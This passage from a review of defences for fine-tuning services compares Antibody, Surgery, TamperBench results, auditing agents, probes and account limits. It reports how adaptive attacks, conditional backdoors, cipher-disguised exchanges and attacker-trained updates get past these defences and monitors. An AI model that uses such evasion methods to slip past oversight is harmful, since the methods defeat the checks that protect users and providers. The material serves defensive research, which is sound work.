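Liu and colleagues found that d_h was positive for about half the heads and negative for the other half. As the harmful share of the training data rose from 0% to 50%, the number of positive heads in a model trained with Lisa rose from 553 to 580. They take this as evidence that positive heads help the model learn harmful behaviour. But the change is small, and a correlation doesn't show that the heads cause the harm. They also disabled heads to test for a causal role, but their account contradicts itself on whether disabling positive heads made the model more or less harmful.

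The defence adds a penalty for positive values to the ordinary loss f(w), where w stands for the weights and N is the number of heads:

f(w) + λ · (1/N) · Σ max(0, d_h)

At each step, the provider computes d_h from its own harmful answers and refusals. It doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful, and Liu and colleagues assume it can't identify them. Like Antibody, Surgery requires the provider to have suitable harmful data. In the experiments, the provider's data and the attacker's came from the same enriched version of BeaverTails.

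The table compares each defence with ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K problems. The ranges cover every harmful share tested, including none.

| | Antibody | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Harmful share of the data | 0% to 25% | 0% to 20% |
| Harmful score, ordinary training | 2.1% to 27.9% | 15.1% to 28.0% |
| Harmful score with the defence | 1.0% to 1.3% | 5.5% to 9.6% |
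| GSM8K accuracy, ordinary training | 10.5% to 12.2% | 64.7% to 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy with the defence | 14.4% to 15.8% | 68.3% to 69.4% |

Both defences kept the harmful score low without reducing accuracy. Antibody's scores are lower, but the models and training methods differed, so the table can't show which defence is better.

Surgery also reduced the harmful score on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SorryBench, from about 30% to between 9% and 13%. Its effect on other tasks was mixed but small. Accuracy stayed at 94.5% on film reviews and fell from 90.3% to 88.6% on sorting news stories by topic.

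Both methods depend on the learning rate. Antibody's harmful score began to rise significantly at ten times the usual rate. Surgery's rose from 8.9% to 23.3% at ten times its usual rate, but the model's maths accuracy fell to 6.2%, so an attacker would gain little from it. At a tenth of the usual rate, Surgery's harmful score was only 1.5%, but accuracy was 19.4%, so the model had not learned the customer's task. A provider that uses either defence should also limit the learning rate.

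### TamperBench: many kinds of tampering

Researchers usually test their own defences with attacks and measures they choose themselves. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test for open-weight models. It covers nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and direct changes to the model's internal representations.

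For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations. They kept the one that produced the most harmful model among those whose score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, fell by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes models that comply with every request but are too damaged to help. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT.

All 21 models in the main test scored at least 0.74 under their worst attack, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of the training methods, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning in advance and reduced the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

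Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven, including Booster, changed the average score under harmful attacks by at most 0.04. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the models still became harmful after an attack. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

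These tests are harsher than anything a customer could do through a fine-tuning service, because the attacker has the model's weights and chooses all the settings. They cover only defences that prepare the model in advance, so they do not directly test Surgery, the constraint on first tokens, or the weights that Antibody applies during the customer's job. They do raise doubts about Antibody's preparation stage, which is closely related to Booster.

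In a weaker test, closer to the conditions of a fine-tuning service, only 2% of the data were harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted the defences' settings to suit this attack. With these settings, Booster reduced the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. TAR reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every adjusted defence.

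Preparation can therefore help when the provider also keeps most harmful data out and limits training. How much it helps depends heavily on the model, and even then it may make the model somewhat less capable. The adjusted version of Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by eight percentage points before any attack.

### Filtering and defensive training together

The 2025 jailbreak study by Li and colleagues tested defensive training on data that had first passed through a filter. The openly harmful dataset had 580 examples, and the filter, Claude Sonnet 4, let through seven to nine of them (1.2% to 1.5%). The provider then trained the model with either backdoor alignment, using 50 safety examples, or the constraint on first tokens. Because the study tested these two training defences separately, it doesn't show how well they would work together.

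The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of five answers was fully harmful.

| Model and test set | Before training | Filter and backdoor alignment | Filter and first-token constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AdvBench | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, AdvBench | 2.8% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AdvBench | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, HEx-PHI | 2.7% | 2.4% | 12.7% |
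| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, HEx-PHI | 5.5% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HEx-PHI | 9.6% | 9.7% | 11.2% |

The attack success rate stayed between 0% and 16.4%, and scores on ARC and GSM8K hardly changed. Backdoor alignment kept the attack success rates of Llama and Qwen about where they were before training. The constraint did somewhat worse in every case, and on HEx-PHI it left Llama's rate nearly five times as high as before training.

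The filter probably accounts for much of the protection. With 50 safety examples, the two-option model gives a compliance rate of 12% with seven harmful examples and 92% with all 580. However, this comparison does not separate the effects of the two layers. Without a training defence, even seven to nine harmful examples could weaken refusal substantially, since ten were enough to remove half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in 2023.

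An adaptive attacker in the same study achieved attack success rates above 97% on AdvBench against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This result does not show whether OpenAI used any training defence. The results for the three open models are more informative because the defences were known, and the adaptive attacker still achieved success rates between 81% and 99%.

### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate protection

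Testing a defence against one fixed attack measures only that attack's success rate. A provider facing adaptive attackers needs to know the highest success rate of any attack they could mount against the defence. That rate can never be lower than the fixed attack's, and the Li study shows that it can be more than 80 percentage points higher.

Researchers widen the gap by choosing a method and settings that work well against the attack in their test. Liu and colleagues recommend a λ of 300 for Surgery, which gave good results on both models they checked. At 500, the harmful score of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 11.3% to 22.2%. An attacker can't change λ, but other changes, such as a new kind of training data, might matter as much.

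Each defence also relies on harmful training data having certain properties. Antibody's weights work if the model is more likely to refuse than to give the harmful answer, and the constraint on first tokens works if the damage happens near the beginning of the answer. Openly harmful examples have these properties because nobody has tried to remove them. The main experiments on Antibody and Surgery mix such examples with harmless ones and include no attacker who knows the defence. Li and colleagues did not test their adaptive attack on Antibody, Surgery, Booster or Lisa. Its success against the two defences they did test suggests that these four might also fail, but does not prove it.

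When other researchers attacked tamper-resistance defences, the best withstood only several hundred harmful training steps. Papers on these defences often claim that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands, according to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues.

Fixed tests are much more reliable for accidental safety loss, because honest customers do not design their data to defeat a defence. After training on dialogue summaries, the constraint on first tokens reduced the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.2%. After training on clean maths data, Surgery reduced the harmful score from 15.1% to 5.5%. A provider could reasonably adopt such a defence for this benefit alone. Surgery added three minutes to a job of about 11 minutes and used about 5% more memory.

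## Testing the finished model and monitoring its use

After fine-tuning, a provider can still catch the removal of safety training. It can test the finished model before the customer uses it, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, and it can monitor the customer's queries and the model's answers. Both methods can catch attacks whose training data looked harmless.

### Why a standard test can miss conditional behaviour

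A model that complies with harmful requests only when the input has a particular feature will look normal on a standard test if none of the test's requests has that feature. Adding more requests hardly helps. If one request in a million contains the feature by chance, a test of 330 requests has about a 0.03% chance of including it.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, by Egler, Schulman and Carlini, gives examples from fine-tuned OpenAI models. The table shows how often five attacked models gave harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests, first in their ordinary form and then after an automated auditor had read the training data and adapted them. Each row comes from a single audit's report.

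| Training data | Ordinary requests | Adapted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that encourage obedience | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| The same examples as 1% of a harmless dataset | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Data based on *No, of Course I Can!* | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Insecure code, with conditional behaviour | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Disguised harmful content | 14.3% | 34.7% |

Five models trained on harmless data scored between 1.7% and 7.3% on the ordinary requests. A pass mark strict enough to fail all the attacked models would therefore have failed all five of these too.

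A tester with access to the training data can look for a recurring feature in it, add that feature to the test requests, and see whether the model's answers change. The tester can then run the adapted requests on the original model to see how much of the change comes from fine-tuning. For the attack in the table's second row, the original model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the adapted requests, and the fine-tuned model gave them to 51.0%.

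*Localize-and-Detect* shows how much harder the search is without the data. Its method compares the word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks where they differ most. It then looks for text that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. In a test on 108 models trained to insert planted content when doing one particular task, the method identified the right task for 56. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

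When the researchers removed the affected task from the list, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. Searching all 141 tasks for recurring text flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. These attacks planted content and did not change the models' refusals, but a provider searching for conditional compliance without knowing where to look would probably face a similar choice between missed attacks and false alarms.

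### An auditing agent with access to the data and both models

Egler and colleagues automated the informed kind of test. Their auditing agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, chooses which tools to use and in what order. It can read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file, and put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models. It can also run HEx-PHI in standard or adapted form, and write and run code. At the end of an audit, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

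The researchers used eight adversarial and five harmless fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all made through OpenAI's service. Two of the attacks tied compliance to particular instructions, two disguised harmful content, and one hid a few adversarial examples in a harmless dataset. Two others taught the model to write insecure code, one of them only under a certain condition. The last trained the model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, and the researchers report more than 1,400 audits in total.

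The table shows how often the agent flagged adversarial jobs in its audits when the researchers set the cutoff to allow a given false positive rate.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
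| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The previous four and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent's best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2%, achieved with the largest set of tools. Access to the data helped the most. Without it, questioning the two models was almost useless because the agent didn't know what to ask.

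The detection rates in the 1% column are much less certain than they look. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, 20 for each of five jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Adding summaries to the set containing the data, questions and adapted benchmark appears to cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding code then appears to raise it to 56.2%. In the 5% column, the detection rates for the same three sets are within three points of one another. A few high scores for harmless jobs probably explain the swings. The 56.2% rate is also the highest of nine results on the same jobs, so it would probably be lower on new jobs.

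With all the tools and the 1% cutoff, the agent detected each attack in at least some of its audits. The number sequences were the hardest to detect, because nothing in them looks harmful. In one audit, the model trained on them answered 4.3% of the standard requests harmfully, slightly less than the original model's 5.3%. The agent missed the few adversarial examples in an otherwise harmless dataset until it could request summaries of the whole file.

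Combining several audits detected more attacks than relying on one. The researchers had a second agent read the results of ten audits, investigate further, and give a final score. Using only the data and questions to both models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Egler and colleagues did not use the more capable Claude Opus 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material. A provider may therefore need a less restricted version of its model for auditing.

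An adaptive attacker could try to produce data that misleads the auditor. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Harmless jobs that looked like attacks

The harmless job that most resembled an attack trained a model to link protein sequences to diseases. The agent often gave it a high score because it thought the model was supplying false medical information. In one audit, the fine-tuned model also answered questions about using proteins as weapons that the original model had refused to answer, and the agent gave the job a 6.

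It gave another 6 to a model trained on insecure code for teaching purposes, which had begun to write insecure code for ordinary requests too. It gave a 4 to a model trained on Kashmiri text because the model no longer refused some harmful requests in that language, although its answers were mostly incoherent. One audit of the number-sequence attack also gave a 6, so no cutoff could separate that audit from those of the protein and teaching jobs.

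Some of these alarms correctly detected a loss of safety in the model, even though the customer meant no harm. The model trained on Alpaca, the set of general instructions, scored just 2 in one audit. In another, the agent disguised a request for ways to destroy property, and the model answered it although the original had refused. A provider would want to know about this kind of accidental safety loss. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently strong auditor can find harmful answers in a harmless customer's model, so finding them does not by itself show that the customer is an attacker.

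A provider should therefore keep the decision about the model separate from the decision about the customer. If the protein model has lost some of its refusals, the provider can withhold it, explain the problem and offer to retrain it with safety examples. To suspend the customer, the provider would need evidence of intent, such as a hidden condition in the data that serves no plausible purpose.

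### How many flags would be correct

Suppose that customers submit 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are adversarial, and that the agent performs as well as its best result.

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 56 |
| Legitimate | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,055 |

Only 56 of the 1,055 flags would be correct, and the agent would miss 44 attacks. Blocking every flagged job would mean turning away about 18 honest customers for each attacker blocked. But the flags would still be useful for deciding which jobs to review, because about one in 19 flagged jobs would be adversarial, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

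For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.056%, or one legitimate job in 1,780. Five harmless jobs are far too few to measure such a rate. Even if an auditor raised no false alarms, it would have to audit more than 5,000 different legitimate jobs before a provider could be 95% confident that its rate was that low. The combined audits are also too few. Zero false alarms in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and repeated audits of the same five jobs give less information than audits of 100 different ones.

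A second audit of each flagged job would help if its errors were independent of the first audit's. It would flag again about 31 of the 56 attacks and only ten of the 999 legitimate jobs, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. But the second audit would probably raise many of the same false alarms, since repeated audits found the protein job suspicious for the same reasons. A reviewer who knew that the customer was a biology laboratory would help more than another run of the same agent.

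### Monitoring requests and answers

Monitoring can catch attacks that an audit misses, because an attacker who wants harmful answers has to ask the model for them. This matters most when the attacker's training data is harmless. The preference pairs that Yoon and colleagues used could pass for an honest customer's file, but the resulting model still receives openly harmful requests and gives harmful answers. An output classifier, which judges each answer before or after the customer receives it, can recognise many of these answers. It can also protect a business that has accidentally weakened its model's safety training and put the model on a public website.

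Fine-tuning does not change a separate classifier, so the customer's training data cannot weaken it, and an attacker has to make the exchange look harmless instead. The classifier also does not alter the answers it allows, whereas having the original model begin each answer would.

The CIFR benchmark tests monitors against attackers who disguise both their requests and the answers. It comes from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, by Youstra and colleagues, who trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B for ordinary purposes and others to exchange disguised harmful content. They compared four monitors:

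- OpenAI's moderation tool.
- A Claude Sonnet model that had not been fine-tuned by the customer and read both the request and the answer.
- The fine-tuned model itself, which judged whether the input was safe.
- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and computes a weighted sum of them.

The Claude monitor and the fine-tuned model had explicit instructions to look for disguised messages. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven tests of each kind.

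| Monitor | Models trained for ordinary purposes | Disguised harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | 65.9% to 99.8% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Claude monitor | 83.0% to 99.7% | 45.8% to 100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 86.0% to 99.9% | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| Linear probe | 99.6% to 100% | 96.8% to 100% |

The moderation tool missed almost all the disguised content. The Claude monitor caught all of it in five of the tests but missed more than half in one, where the disguised text looked like ordinary writing. The fine-tuned model did better on that test, presumably because it had learned to read the disguised text. But a provider cannot rely on a model's judgement of itself if an attacker chose its training data.

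The probe detected 99.4% of the disguised content on average. The study claims over 99% detection, which is true of the average and of six of the seven tests, but the probe detected 96.8% of one variant that was absent from its training. A probe trained only on undisguised text did much worse on unfamiliar disguises, and adding a single family of disguises to its training improved detection substantially. The result therefore depends on the provider having seen similar disguises before.

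The probe's error rate on models trained for ordinary purposes was at most 0.4% in any test. CIFR tests these models on both harmless and openly harmful requests, so this figure may combine false alarms with missed harm. If all the errors were false alarms, a 0.4% rate would mean 4,000 wrongly flagged requests per million. Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate", and a provider can lower them by moving the cutoff, though the probe would then detect less harm. The ordinary tasks were general questions, school subjects and protein science, so the results are weak evidence of how the probe would perform for hospitals or security companies.

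The researchers did not test adaptive attackers or the kind of attack Davies and colleagues describe, in which every request and answer is harmless by itself. Against that kind of attack, a monitor that judges one exchange at a time has the same limit as per-sample screening of the training data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) examines monitors that follow a whole series of messages in order. On tasks split into smaller steps, these monitors distinguished misuse from legitimate use well, even when running on a model with two billion weights. On another kind of misuse, one version performed poorly at every model size.

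### Keeping probes accurate after fine-tuning

A probe reads the internal state of the model the customer has changed. If fine-tuning shifts that state, a probe made for the original model may stop working, even if the customer did not intend this.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and applied them unchanged after routine updates to the models. AUC, the usual measure of a probe's accuracy, is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. It fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% of cases after the model's weights were compressed to save memory. Probes for personal data lost the most accuracy, and those for harmful requests ranked in the middle. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models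 usually still contained the information but in a different form.

The number of false alarms can change even if the AUC does not. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful requests still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but more harmless requests cross the fixed cutoff. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the provider sets the cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so that 1% of harmless requests exceed it. Raising all scores by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false positive rate to about 15%. Lowering them by one standard deviation would reduce it to 0.04%, but the probe would also miss more harmful requests.

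Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in public models. They set a cutoff for 1% false positives and compared the false positive rate before and after updates in 18 cases. The rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a provider that checked only AUC would have missed these shifts.

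To reset the cutoff, the provider only has to run a stored set of harmless requests through the updated model and choose the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. A small stored set gives a less accurate result. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used 100 harmless requests to set a cutoff for 5% false positives on compromised versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the actual rates ranged from 4% to 9%.

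The stored requests should be the provider's own harmless requests rather than the customer's traffic, which an attacker controls. With 1,000 stored requests, a 1% cutoff depends on roughly the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful requests, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

Duan proposes another repair, which uses unlabelled requests to map the updated model's activations back to the original's. It restored enough AUC to count as a success in all 111 cases that needed repair. But Shire and Kim found that such a mapping often left the false positive rate far from its target, so the provider would still have to reset the cutoff.

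Other evidence that probes carry over between models is more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes from a base model still work on models derived from it by distillation (training on another model's answers). Youstra and colleagues trained their probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, which they consider essential to its success on unfamiliar disguises. A provider with thousands of customer models could also train a probe on activations from many of them, and reset the cutoff automatically for each new model.

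These measures can still fail against someone who trains the model to evade the probe. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who produced the update and knew the probe. In three of five runs, the attacker reduced detection of one targeted category of harm without triggering either of two checks that needed no new labels. A later test with labelled harmful requests from each category revealed the problem. Customers of a fine-tuning service control only the data and a few settings, so the same attack would be harder for them.

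### Cost, delay and privacy

An audit with access to the data and both models took Egler and colleagues several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 they paid for an average fine-tuning job. The relative cost is higher for small jobs, since Yoon and colleagues paid between $0.10 and $1.70 for theirs. Combining ten audits would cost at least ten times as much as one, so a provider could run a single audit on every job and combine ten only for suspicious ones.

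The provider pays for an audit once per model but for monitoring on every request. The cost of a language-model monitor depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. In a conversation with 20 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads 10.5 times as much text as one that reads each message only once.

A probe costs far less to run than a language model used as a monitor because it uses activations the model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes outperformed several language-model monitors in a preliminary comparison on one dataset.

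Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model judges only those with intermediate scores. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than sending all of them, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. Google has since used probes of this kind in Gemini, but the researchers don't say whether they cover customers' fine-tuned models. The methods also did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

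A probe run on the request can stop the model before it starts to answer, but an output classifier needs some of the answer first. The provider must either hold the answer back until the classifier has checked it, which slows every legitimate reply, or show it as the model writes it and interrupt if the classifier flags it. By then, the customer may have read the important part. Reviewing conversations the next day doesn't delay replies, but the attacker keeps the answers.

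Automatic checks with few false alarms are better for privacy. A probe can run inside the system that serves the model and store only a score. An auditing agent reads the training data, which may include medical or financial records, and if the provider uses another company's model as the auditor, those records leave the provider's control. Human review exposes the most private data. In the example with 100,000 jobs, reviewers would open the files of 999 honest customers to find 56 attackers. The method in *Localize-and-Detect* does not read the training data, but it misses almost every attack on a task outside its list.

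### Limits on queries and accounts

If a provider only blocks the requests that its monitor flags, an attacker can keep rephrasing them until one succeeds. Suspending the account changes this. Suppose that the monitor blocks each harmful request with probability d, independently of the others, and that the provider suspends the account after k blocked requests. On average, the attacker then receives

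k · (1 − d) / d

harmful answers before losing access.

| Requests blocked (d) | Suspension after 1 block | Suspension after 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 answers | 1.1 answers |
| 50% | 1 answer | 10 answers |
| 10% | 9 answers | 90 answers |
| 1% | 99 answers | 990 answers |

Even if a monitor misses half of all harmful requests, an attacker will get few of them answered if the provider suspends the account soon after detecting one. The formula is too optimistic if the monitor consistently misses certain kinds of harmful request, because an attacker who finds a disguise the monitor never detects can keep using it.

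Suspending accounts quickly is difficult because honest customers also have requests blocked. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a business that sends 10,000 a day will have about ten blocked daily, and a fixed limit of ten would suspend it within about a day. The provider could instead compare each customer's rate of blocked requests with the rate for similar businesses, and have a person review the account before suspending it. An attacker could lower their rate by also sending many harmless requests, although this costs money and takes time.

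Request limits are most useful while a review is under way. If a review takes two days and a new customer can send 500 requests a day, an attacker can obtain at most 1,000 answers before the provider acts. With a limit of 20 a day, the maximum is 40. Few businesses could run a public product on 20 requests a day, but many could test a new model with a low limit that rises as the account builds a record.

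How much a query limit hinders an attacker depends on what they want. Someone who needs one set of instructions may get it from a single answer. The attack Davies and colleagues tested is much slower, because it yields only multiple-choice answers, and a choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information. A query limit also weakens attacks that depend on asking repeatedly until the model complies.

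Account action affects audits in a similar way. If each audit independently caught 56.2% of attacks and a rejected customer could try again, an attacker would have an 82% chance of getting at least one of three jobs through. If the provider closed the account after the first confirmed attack, the chance would stay at 44% per account. Confirmation matters because about 95% of the flags in the base-rate example were wrong.

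An attacker whose account is suspended also loses the fine-tuned model. To continue, they have to open another account, then pay for the training and pass every check again.
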